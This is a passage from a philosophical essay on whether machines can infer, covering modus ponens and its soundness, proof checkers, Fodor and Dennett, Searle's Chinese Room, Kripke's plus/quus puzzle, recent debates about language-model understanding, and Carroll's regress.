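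Peirce also thought that every machine has two weaknesses: it can do only what its makers built it to do, and it cannot choose between possible procedures. He mentioned a theorem about ten straight lines in a plane. Its proof uses a few premises and 70 or 80 very simple steps, but he could not see how a machine would find its way through them.

Alan Turing dealt with much of the first weakness in 1936. He broke down the work of a clerk with pencil and paper into steps such as reading one symbol, replacing it with another and moving to the next square. He then described a single machine that could carry out any procedure made of such steps, given a coded description of the procedure. Twenty years later, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw addressed the second weakness with a program called the Logic Theorist. It worked backwards from the statement it was trying to prove, using rules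 of thumb to choose which earlier results to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

The rules of thumb were fallible, which is why the program failed on the other 14. But they could not make it prove something false, because a sequence of steps counted as a proof only if every step obeyed the rules of logic. A machine can therefore find a proof by guessing, as people often do, without making the proof any less certain.

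### A rule that works and a rule that fails

A very small machine can show why the rules can be trusted. It stores lines of symbols and has one rule, the *modus ponens* of the earlier examples: from X and X→Y, write Y, where X and Y are any strings of symbols. The machine finds a line with an arrow and compares the symbols to the left of the arrow, one by one, with each of the other lines. If it finds an exact match, it copies the symbols to the right of the arrow onto a new line. This procedure does not depend on what the symbols mean.

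Let R mean "it rained last night", W "the streets are wet" and S "the streets are slippery". Given the first three lines below, the machine adds the last two.

1. R (premise)
2. R→W (premise)
3. W→S (premise)
4. W (from lines 1 and 2)
5. S (from lines 3 and 4)

Logicians define the arrow so that X→Y is false when X is true and Y is false, and true in every other case. A truth table sets out all the possibilities:

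| X | Y | X→Y |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The machine writes Y only when it already has both X and X→Y. X→Y is false when X is true and Y is false, so if X and X→Y are both true, Y must be true too. A single use of the rule therefore never leads from truths to a falsehood.

To show that the same holds for a derivation of any length, logicians use mathematical induction. Assuming that all the premises are true, they show that the first line is true, and that any later line is true if all the lines before it are. The first line must be a premise, because the rule needs two earlier lines to work on, so it is true. Any later line is either a premise, which is true by assumption, or some Y that the machine derived from X and X→Y on earlier lines. If those lines are true, then by the truth table Y is true as well.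 Line 2 is therefore true because line 1 is, line 3 is true because lines 1 and 2 are, and so on to the end of the derivation.

If the rule is changed to "from Y and X→Y, write X", the machine makes the same sort of comparison, but it matches the symbols to the right of the arrow and copies those to the left. In the third row of the table, Y and X→Y are both true and X is false, so this rule can lead from truths to a falsehood. In the case of the burst water main, the machine writes R although it did not rain. If it also has the true premise "if there was a thunderstorm, it rained", it then writes that there was a thunderstorm.

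The two machines could have identical circuits and differ only in a few stored instructions. Physical laws explain every line from either machine equally well. So a complete physical explanation of a conclusion doesn't settle whether anyone should believe it. That depends on which rule the physical causes carry out. The two machines are a precise example of Anscombe's objection that a nonrational cause need not be an irrational one.

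A similar argument arose in London in November 1952, after the physicist Donald MacKay gave a talk, published as *From Mechanism to Mind* (1953), explaining how a machine could make deductions by doing binary arithmetic on facts coded as strings of ones and zeros. H. Martyn Cundy, citing Lewis and Haldane, objected that if other people's apparent reasoning turned out to have mechanical causes, he would "at once reject it as valid Reason". MacKay replied that asking whether reason is mechanical makes no more sense than asking whether algebra is chalky. He argued that even a computer's conclusions are not the "product" of the electrical causes that make them appear, and that showing that they follow requires the language of logic.

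An engineer who traces a computer's circuits and reads its stored instructions can find out which of the two rules it applies, and can then work out from the truth table whether to rely on it. The circuits therefore have more to do with the computer's logic than chalk has with algebra, although MacKay was right that no list of voltages shows by itself that a conclusion follows.

### Fodor and Dennett on syntax and meaning

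Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, suggested that Hobbes's insight had perhaps at last found its scientific home in cognitive science, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Jerry Fodor developed the most influential philosophical version of this idea, arguing that people think in a "language of thought", a system of symbols in the brain with its own grammar. On this view, to believe that it rained is to have a symbol in the brain that means "it rained" and plays the role of a belief. In the accompanying account of reasoning, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the symbols have both syntax and meaning, but the processes that operate on them respond only to the syntax. Fodor compared a symbol's syntax to the shape of a key, which determines which locks the key will open.

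For this to explain reasoning, the syntax has to keep in step with the meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle, a leading critic of the theory, describes the mathematical result that its supporters rely on. Within certain limits, formal relations between sentences can entirely mirror the relations of meaning between the propositions they express. The induction above is one half of such a result for a single rule, since it shows that whatever the machine derives does follow from the premises. For the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", logicians have also proved the other half: a suitable set of formal rules can derive everything that follows. (Gödel's theorems set limits for richer subjects such as arithmetic.)

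Fodor generalised this idea, suggesting that a brain could be organised in the same way, so that the causal powers of its symbols run parallel to their meanings. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, a discussion of his book *Psychosemantics*, describes the contents of thoughts as having causal powers through a syntactic structure that reflects their semantic relations. Fodor can therefore answer Hasker and Reppert when they ask why a thought occurs. The woman thinks that the streets are wet because her earlier thoughts had forms that set off the rule, and thoughts with those forms are about rain and wet streets. Hasker and Reppert could still object that only the form causes her conclusion. But if form and content always go together, she will reach the same conclusions as she would if the content itself caused them.

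Fodor did not think his theory explained all reasoning. To choose the simplest explanation of some evidence, a scientist has to consider how well each candidate fits with everything else she believes, which the form of a single sentence does not show. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that processes that respond only to the form of individual symbols could not account for this kind of thinking. His theory is therefore most convincing for deduction, where the form of the premises and the conclusion is enough.

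Daniel Dennett agreed that the brain's parts respond only to physical form, but he did not think the brain had to contain anything like sentences. *An Overview of My Work in Philosophy* describes brains as syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines. A semantic engine would respond directly to meanings, which he thought no brain could do. But evolution could design brains that very reliably do what a semantic engine would do. A frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things will usually catch flies, even if its eye cannot distinguish a fly from a pellet.

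This is a weaker claim than Fodor's, because the match is only approximate and no proof guarantees it. The frog does well in a pond but badly in a laboratory where someone rolls pellets past it. Dennett's theory can therefore explain why a creature is reliable in the conditions it evolved in, but it gives no assurance that the creature will be reliable in others.

Dennett later used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for this kind of ability. He credited Turing with the insight that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. In his view, comprehension is real but comes in degrees, and a brain builds it from many simpler competences that do not require it.

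Some critics think Dennett concedes too much when he says that brains only mimic a response to meaning, because it would follow that people who see that a conclusion follows are never doing what they take themselves to be doing. The concession does little to weaken a claim about reliability, since a close enough imitation gives the right answers. It matters more to the question of whether a brain infers anything. To answer that question, Dennett must also claim that comprehension is just a rich enough collection of competences, and machines like the one with a single rule do not show this.

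### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians and programmers use proof checkers to apply the small machine's guarantee to real problems. They first write the theorem in a formal language, whose rules determine exactly which strings of symbols are statements. Each step of the proof must apply a permitted rule to earlier results. A part of the program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed list of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one.

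A proof checker usually includes much other software that searches for useful results and fills in routine steps, but nobody has to trust that software. In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues designed a system called LCF in which only a few basic functions, now called the kernel, could create what the system treated as a theorem. A mistake elsewhere might prevent someone from completing a proof, but it could not turn a falsehood into a theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, a later system of this kind, is a few hundred lines long, so one person can read all of it. The kernel applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a mathematician, a random search or a language model.

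Checking by hand becomes less dependable as proofs get longer. Suppose each step of a handwritten proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an unnoticed error, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a proof of 1,000 steps has no such error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 steps, it is less than 1 in 20,000. With a proof checker, the induction applies to a derivation of any length, so anyone with good reason to trust the kernel can also trust proofs that no person will ever read in full, including some that AI systems wrote in 2026.

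The kernel itself may still contain programming mistakes, and the developers of Coq, a widely used checker now called Rocq, have found and corrected several in theirs. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk, because a false theorem would be accepted only if both kernels had faults that allowed it. The hardware can also fail, for example when a stray particle changes a bit in the computer's memory. This is more likely during a longer run, but repeating the check on another computer will nearly always reveal the error.

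A checker does not protect against errors in the axioms, the statements a proof takes for granted. Suppose someone adopts as axioms both that there is a fastest motion and that every motion could be faster. Leibniz's wheel shows that these cannot both be true. In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so even a kernel with no faults would accept a proof that 0 = 1. The induction guarantees true conclusions only if the premises are true, and here they cannot all be true.

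People can also state the wrong theorem. A programmer who wants to prove that a program sorts lists might state only that its output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, and the checker will accept a valid proof that it does. The kernel does not compare the formal statement with what the programmer wanted, so someone has to do that to notice the mistake.

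### Where there are no written rules

The proof that the small machine preserves truth began with the rule its builders gave it. In the same 1952 talk, MacKay imagined a machine without any such rule, a kind of typewriter that printed whole words from a vocabulary of 5,000. It chose each word at random but favoured those that made sense after the words before. After "eaten my", for example, it would favour words for food. He suggested that the machine could learn these preferences for itself from enough ordinary English text.

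A modern language model is far more complex than MacKay's typewriter, but it has no written rule of inference either, so there is nothing to check against a truth table and the induction cannot begin. The model may still draw true conclusions very regularly, but only experiments can show whether it does. If a checker accepts a formal proof the model writes, the guarantee covers only that proof.

### What the designers' insight contributes

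The guarantee for the small machine came from people who understood it. They reasoned that if both earlier lines are true, the first row of the table applies, and that if the first row applies, Y is true. That reasoning uses *modus ponens*, so someone who did not find the rule convincing could not have followed the proof that it works. A proof checker can verify a formal version of the argument, but somebody still has to understand what that version states.

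It doesn't follow that the designers' insight is part of what makes the machine reliable. Suppose lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to fuse some parts into an exact copy of the small machine. The copy would apply the same rule, and nothing in the induction depends on who built the machine. As long as people read its symbols the same way, the copy's conclusions would be true whenever its premises were. The designers' insight explains why the original machine exists and gives people a reason to trust it. They would have no such reason to trust the copy until they examined it.

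Like Hasker, Cundy attributed any order a machine displays to the machine's builders. But the builder in Peirce's example gets the connection from A to C without having to add it or even think of it.

A machine that has to work for years depends more on people's understanding. Dunning reports that while the clockmaker was building the logic piano, Jevons visited him almost every day and had him complete each step separately, so that Jevons could check his own plan. A bent rod could later have made the finished piano give wrong answers, and nothing in it would have detected the fault. According to a catalogue summary of his manuscript *Reasoning and Instinct*, Peirce held that logical machines do not strictly reason, because they cannot criticise themselves or correct defects that arise.

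If a machine's reliability is judged over years of use, the people who inspect and repair it are part of the reliable process. Engineers have mechanised some of this inspection and repair. Memory chips can correct certain errors automatically, and two computers can run the same calculation and stop if their results differ. These methods catch only some kinds of fault, but people also overlook many of their own mistakes, so this limitation does not completely distinguish machines from people.

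The designers also decide how people should read the machine's symbols, which nobody has done in the scrapyard. Peirce noticed that the display of another logic machine, built by Allan Marquand, had several correct interpretations. For example, a user could take the small letters as affirmative and the capitals as negative, provided that "and" and "or" also changed places. But if the arrow in the small machine meant "or", the machine would write Y whenever it had X and "X or Y", even when X was true and Y was false. Its circuits would be the same, but it would no longer preserve truth.

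## Whether a machine's symbols mean anything to the machine

The people who use the small machine decide whether its arrow means "if ... then" or "or", but nobody has to decide what the woman's thought is about when she thinks that rain wets the streets. Thoughts are about things and represent them as being a certain way, a feature philosophers call *intentionality*. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's symbols could have intentionality of their own or could only get it from people. The answer affects whether a machine can infer, because a conclusion is a claim about something, and a string of symbols that means nothing to the machine hardly seems to be a claim that the machine has reached.

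### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that programs understand nothing comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). The paper discusses programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, one of these programs would answer that he did not. The story doesn't say so, but the program has stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" believed that such a program literally understands the story.

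Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, for choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the rules "a program", and the symbols he passes back "answers". Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, but he does this by understanding them.

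Searle does everything with the Chinese that a computer running the program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of it. He concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding or, as he later put it, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

Searle thought that a purely physical system can understand. He says that a machine could obviously think, because people are such machines. In his view, the brain's biology produces understanding, much as a plant's chemistry produces sugar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target was functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. Lewis therefore could not have used Searle's argument against naturalism without rejecting Searle's account of the brain.

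Searle's argument also gives no reason to expect wrong answers, since he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the people outside passed in the Chinese for "it rained last night" and "if it rained last night, the streets are wet", and asked whether the streets were wet, the room would return the right answer as regularly as a Chinese speaker would. The claim that a real system without understanding would eventually fail on an unfamiliar question is a prediction that experiments could test, and Searle's argument does not depend on it.

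### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

Searle presented the argument at several universities and recorded the replies. At Berkeley, people told him that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

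Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle objects that the English subsystem knows the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also thinks that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach would count as understanding too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

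Having the man memorise the rules does not settle the matter as neatly as Searle suggests. Someone could carry out every step of a chess program by hand, or even in his head, and produce strong moves without knowing that the symbols had anything to do with chess. So a process can have abilities that the person carrying it out lacks, and the man's ignorance of Chinese does not by itself show that nothing in him understands it. But playing good chess may not require understanding. Searle accuses his critics of assuming that the right answers show understanding, and they can accuse him of assuming that only the man could understand.

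According to the robot reply, from Yale, the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough, since the robot adds causal connections with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he returns move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this and understands no more than before.

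This answer again depends on what the man knows. The connection between an eye and a neuron in the visual part of a brain may help explain why the neuron's activity represents what the eye sees, even though the neuron isn't aware of the connection. If symbols get their meaning from such connections, it doesn't matter whether the man is aware of them.

The brain-simulator reply replaces Schank's program with one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In Searle's version, the man opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. When he has opened the right valves, an answer in Chinese comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the form of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to produce intentionality.

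A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, so a simulation can leave out what matters. But a computer that simulates a person adding 7 and 5 gets 12, which is as correct as the person's answer. Likewise, a simulated reasoner's conclusions are true or false in the same cases as the original's. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like the rain or the addition. Searle does not say which powers of the brain produce understanding and leaves that question to biology.

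### Where symbols could get their meaning

Philosophers have proposed several theories of how a physical state could mean something without an interpreter. The simplest, which Dretske developed, begins with indication. Tree rings indicate a tree's age because the two vary together, and a state of a frog's brain might represent flies because flies normally cause it. This theory does not easily account for mistakes. If pellets also cause that state, then perhaps it represents "fly or pellet", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake.

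Fodor's solution is that one of the two causal connections depends on the other. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but it would not if horses did not also cause that thought. Horses would still cause the thought if cows did not, so the thought is about horses. Ruth Millikan looks to biological function instead. On her theory, the frog's state represents food because states of that kind helped the frog's ancestors survive by leading them to food. A pellet sets off the state but is not food, so the frog is mistaken.

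None of this explains much about the arrow's meaning, since the world contains no object "if" that could cause the symbol to appear. On a third kind of theory, a symbol's meaning depends on its role in reasoning, so an arrow means "if ... then" partly because a system that has both X and X→Y derives Y.

A machine could in principle meet the conditions of any of these theories, though Millikan's would require a suitable history, such as having been designed or trained. Searle could still object that the causes and roles they describe might all be present without anything meaning anything to the machine. He needs a reason to think that meaning requires more, and he tried to give one in two arguments published in 1990, which also bear more directly on inference than the Chinese Room does.

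### Whether a computer follows rules

Searle's Chinese Room argument took it for granted that a computer handles symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he withdraws this assumption. A physicist can discover that part of a circuit is at 4 volts, but not that it is a 1, because engineers could have chosen 7 volts to stand for 1 and 4 for 0. Searle compares computers with chairs, since explorers might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. He also suggests that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure.

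Searle applies this to rules. Someone doing long division on paper consciously follows the steps, and this explains what she writes. An electronic computer, he says, is "not literally following any rules at all", but it behaves exactly as if it were, which is good enough for practical purposes. If inferring means following a rule, on his view the small machine only behaves as if it inferred, but its conclusions are no less dependable.

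Dennett and others try to explain a computer's abilities by breaking them down into simpler steps. A computer might multiply six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, and add by changing 0s and 1s, which requires no intelligence. Searle replies that somebody still has to interpret the voltages as 0s and 1s, so even the simplest level depends on an observer.

The claim about the wall is the weakest part of this argument. Hilary Putnam had given a more careful version, in which a rock passes through seven one-minute stages between 12:00 and 12:07. If the odd-numbered stages count as state A and the even-numbered ones as state B, the rock has gone through ABABABA, the same sequence as a program that alternates between two states. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that a system implements a program only if it *would* also make the right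 changes in other circumstances, including changes that never come up in a particular run. The program that concluded that the streets were wet would have concluded that the roofs were white if its premises had been about snow. Putnam's argument doesn't show that a rock would do anything similar.

Chalmers admits that some very simple programs remain too easy to implement. A rock containing a clock and a dial would count as running any program that takes no input. He therefore uses a stricter test for programs whose states have several parts, and few physical systems pass it.

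Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with the more limited claim that, over a finite period, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does in a single run. This may be a problem for the view that running a program produces experience, if experience depends only on what actually happens during the run. It doesn't affect claims about reliability, because they concern what a system would conclude from other premises, and a single sequence does not show that.

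More than one description can pass even Chalmers's test, since, as Shagrir points out, one physical system may implement several automata at once. Suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, each at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise middle. If only "high" counts as true, the output is true exactly when both inputs are, so this is an "and" gate. If "middle" also counts as true, the output is true when at least one input is, so it is an "or" gate. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input.

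Searle is therefore right that the physics alone doesn't make this an "and" gate, but the physics does determine how the gate responds to any combination of voltages. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, base their reply to Searle on this difference. People choose the label "1", but a transistor opens or closes whatever they call its voltage. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes Searle's side, concluding that computational structure has significance only for an observer. Both works are mainly about whether computation could produce consciousness, which the behaviour of a gate does not settle. For reliability, it is enough that the gate's responses are fixed and that its users always read them the same way.

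### The connection principle

Searle's other argument from 1990 concerns unconscious thought. According to his *connection principle*, an unconscious state is genuinely mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every intentional state has an "aspectual shape", meaning that it represents things in one way and not another. Someone who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same thing.
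2. No description of behaviour or of neurons fully captures this shape.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing of it exists except neurons and their activity.
4. So it must get its shape from its relation to something else, and the only candidate is the conscious thought that those neurons could produce.

By this standard, the woman still believes while asleep that rain wets streets, because the belief can become conscious. But linguists and psychologists describe rules of grammar and vision that nobody could become aware of using. Searle thinks the brain merely behaves as if it followed such rules. A machine that could never be conscious would have no unconscious beliefs either, so it could not draw unconscious inferences from them.

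Ludwig accepts the principle but thinks Searle's argument fails because its second step is ambiguous. The step may mean only that facts about neurons do not logically entail an aspectual shape. Neurons could then still cause a state to have one, and we would not need to look for a link with consciousness. Or the step may mean that neurons cannot cause a state to have an aspectual shape. But then they could not do so for conscious states either, and Searle believes they do. If he says that only the neurons behind unconscious states lack this power, he assumes what he set out to prove.

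Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle has no version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. One difficulty is that a state may become a different state when it becomes conscious. A word on the tip of someone's tongue affects her guesses about its first letter and number of syllables, but it has very different effects once she remembers it, so it is not obvious that the same state was first unconscious and then conscious.

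Fodor and Lepore do find it plausible that a creature that could never be conscious would have no intentional states. They set this claim aside because cognitive science studies people, who are conscious at least some of the time, but it is the claim that matters most for computers. They also complain that Searle's only argument for a link with consciousness is that he can think of nothing else that would distinguish real intentionality from the imitation. They say he has not explained why the difference couldn't be relative humidity. Indication, function and role in reasoning are more serious candidates, and Searle would have to rule them out.

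### Plus, quus and modus ponens

Even if a machine can follow a rule, something has to settle which rule it follows. Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation defined as follows:

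- if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, then *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*;
- otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

Every sum she has done agrees with both plus and quus. If she meant quus, the answer that fits her past meaning is 5. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can ask whether she meant *quount* by "count", which gives 5 for a large enough heap. Kripke concludes that no fact about her past behaviour or her state of mind settles what she meant. His own solution is that we can say she means plus because her answers agree with those of the people around her.

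The same doubt applies to the small machine. Suppose its memory holds half a million symbols. Everything it will ever do fits *modus ponens*, but it also fits this rule: "from X and X→Y, write Y if the lines contain fewer than a million symbols; otherwise write R." The two rules differ only for lines too long for the machine to store.

Suppose that on a hot afternoon a faulty chip makes the machine write S, "the streets are slippery", when *modus ponens* requires W, "the streets are wet". Calling this a malfunction assumes that the machine's rule is *modus ponens*. If its rule were "apply *modus ponens*, except when that chip overheats", it would have worked correctly. Kripke answers that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. This works for the original machine, but the copy that lightning made in the scrapyard had no designer, so by this standard nothing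 it did could count as a malfunction.

### Ross's argument that thought is not physical

Kripke's sceptic treats people and machines alike. James Ross turned the problem into an argument for a difference between them in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). He argued that:

1. Some thinking, such as adding or reasoning by *modus ponens*, has a determinate form. It is exactly that operation and no other.
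2. No physical process has a determinate form, because its features always fit several incompatible operations.
3. So such thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross defended the first premise by arguing that if people never really added or used *modus ponens*, but only did something similar in the cases so far, they would never reason validly. Anyone who argued for that conclusion would be relying on the kind of reasoning it rules out.

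Edward Feser defended Ross in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013). Some critics say that Ross shows only that people cannot tell from the evidence which operation a machine performs. Feser replies that even complete knowledge of the physical facts would not settle the question. For example, nothing in the physical properties of a drawn triangle makes it stand for triangles in general rather than a slice of pizza. He also argues that Kripke's doubt about people is self-defeating, because a sceptic must grasp the difference between plus and quus to state the problem.

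The second premise looks weaker once someone examines a machine's workings. An adding machine with a column of gears for each digit works out 68 + 57 from right to left. It adds 8 and 7, shows 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to make 12, which gives 125. A machine that computed quus would need an extra mechanism to change its output once a number reached 57, and this machine has none. Each column receives two digits and possibly a carry, so an engineer could test all 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases.

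This machine's dispositions, including what it would do in cases that never arise, therefore rule out quus. They don't rule out operations that differ from addition only for numbers too long for the machine. An engineer could say that the machine would add those numbers too if someone attached more columns of the same kind, but Kripke would ask why that counts as the right way to extend it. Dispositions also cannot explain what makes an answer a mistake, because a machine with a worn gear is disposed to give the wrong answer.

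An account based on function can explain mistakes, because a thing's function is what it is supposed to do. A designer gives an adding machine its function, and on theories like Millikan's, natural selection or learning gives functions to parts of the brain. But functions may be indeterminate as well. Frogs survived by catching flies, which were also small dark moving things, so their evolutionary history may not settle whether the frog's eye is supposed to detect flies or small dark moving things. Appealing to the designer's intention to settle a machine's function assumes that the designer's own thoughts are determinate.

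The problem also applies to people. A person has a finite brain, has done only a finite number of sums, and makes mistakes. If her dispositions and history are enough to make her thought a case of addition, similar facts could do the same for a machine. If they aren't, Ross needs some other account of what makes her thought determinate. Calling the thought immaterial doesn't provide one, since the sceptic can still ask what makes an immaterial state a grasp of plus rather than quus.

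Feser's reply to the sceptic is a good reason to believe that people can tell plus from quus, but it does not show that their thoughts exclude every possible alternative to plus. A physical account of the brain may need to explain only the weaker ability. Valid reasoning does not clearly require more either, since, as Anscombe noted, an argument is valid whatever causes someone to state it. The chapter *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* makes the related point that the mechanisms underlying representation could be entirely causal even if nobody can define correctness, or representation itself, in causal terms.

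### Recent claims about language models

The man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules that somebody wrote for him. Language models have revived the dispute because nobody wrote rules for what they say, and they can discuss almost any subject.

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that a model's words would have no meaning of their own even if the model were conscious. He imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs that he cannot read. The copier is conscious and acts deliberately, and an Egyptologist may find the result meaningful, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski thinks meaning requires commitment to truth, that is, states that can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. In his view, models lack such states because training adjusts them to make likely predictions.

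The copying case shows that being conscious while producing symbols is not enough to understand them, but the claim about training is less convincing. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet people came to care about truth, so the process that shaped a system does not settle what it can represent. Later training may also reward a model for answers that pass a check, such as a correct proof. Deciding what a model represents requires evidence about its internal workings as well as its training goal.

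*Understanding without Consciousness*, by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, takes the opposite view. It distinguishes the structure of meanings from the experience of grasping them. For example, once mathematicians had defined a group, a set with an operation that obeys certain rules, many further facts about groups were true even though nobody had thought of them yet. The paper claims that language models respond to relations between meanings of this kind, and so understand without experiencing anything. It also cites Christopher Manning's view that understanding comes in degrees and consists of a rich network of connections between words and knowledge of the world.

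The example of groups shows that mathematical facts can hold when nobody is thinking about them, but not that a system understands those facts whenever its output agrees with them, as the logic piano's did. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi agree with Searle that the original room understands nothing, because they think its rulebook is too primitive to model relations between meanings. But Searle allowed any program, and someone with enough time could carry out a language model's calculations by hand. If a model understands and the room does not, the difference must lie in how the steps are organised. Searle would deny that any organisation of formal steps is enough for understanding.

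### Whether unsettled meaning makes conclusions less reliable

If the sceptics are right about machines, nothing about the small machine determines what its arrow means. This table gives four possible readings.

| X | Y | if X, then Y | X and Y | X if and only if Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** | **false** | **false** | **true** |
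| false | true | true | false | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |

Only the second row matters, because *modus ponens* preserves truth as long as X→Y is false there. The first three readings meet this condition, but "or" does not. Of the sixteen ways to fill in a column with "true" and "false", eight have "false" in the second row, and the rule preserves truth on all eight.

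The machine therefore doesn't need to mean a particular one of the eight readings. If its premises are true on any of them, its conclusion is true on the same reading. But its users have to be consistent, because someone who enters premises on one reading and interprets the results on another can end up with a falsehood. On a dry night, for example, "if it rained, the streets are wet" may be true while "it rained and the streets are wet" is false. The same applies to plus and quus. If people use "+" for addition, a machine that prints 125 for 68 + 57 has given the right answer, whether or not it means anything by the symbol.

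Kripke's sceptic could object that nothing settles what the users mean either. But then nothing would settle whether anyone's conclusions are true, so the objection would apply to people as much as to machines.

Meaning could still help explain why a system is reliable. A language model whose internal states track whether it has rained may answer an unfamiliar question better than one that has only learned which phrases go together. On some of the theories above, tracking the rain in this way is part of what gives a state meaning. Searle would say that this tracking is not enough for meaning, but he would have no reason to expect the model to answer any worse.

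## The view that inferring requires seeing that the conclusion follows

Many philosophers would deny that a machine draws conclusions from its symbols, even if the symbols meant something to it. The woman who concludes that the streets are wet can see that this follows from her premises. According to Laurence BonJour, nobody could justify a conclusion without this kind of rational insight. Under Boghossian's taking condition, she would not even be inferring unless she took her premises to support her conclusion and drew it because of that.

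### BonJour's case for rational insight

In *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998), BonJour argued that people who reject rational insight must also give up most of their other beliefs. Experience directly justifies only beliefs about what someone observes at a particular time and place. A woman can look out and see one wet street, but she has to infer beliefs about last night's rain or about streets in general. Her inference is good only if it is true that, given her observations, the conclusion is true or at least likely. Experience cannot directly justify this conditional claim, because the conclusion concerns things she has not observed. If she infers the claim from other observations, that inference depends on another conditional claim of the same kind. BonJour concludes that people must be able to see by thought alone that some conclusions follow, and that rejecting all such insight would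 be "intellectual suicide".

In a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, BonJour says that the most basic reasons of this kind come from immediate insight that a claim is necessarily true. Others come from insight that a claim can be derived from such claims, or from a chain of such derivations, so a long proof needs an insight at every step.

BonJour admits that insight is fallible. The logician Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic partly on a principle that implies, roughly, that for every condition there is a set of the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell showed that this seemingly obvious claim leads to a contradiction when the condition is "is a set that does not contain itself". BonJour thinks that further reflection can correct such mistakes, as it did here, and that a mistaken insight may still justify a belief until someone finds the error.

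His argument assumes that the woman needs a reason for the step to her conclusion as well as reasons for her premises. Someone who thinks the step need only be reliable will reject this assumption. The assumption also creates a difficulty that Lewis Carroll described in 1895.

### Carroll's regress

In a dialogue by Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid's geometry:

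- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing claim:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants it and Achilles writes it down. But when Achilles says that Z now follows from A, B and C, the Tortoise points out that this is yet another claim:

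- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D too but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that he logically has to, so the Tortoise has Achilles write that down as E. Months later they have written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

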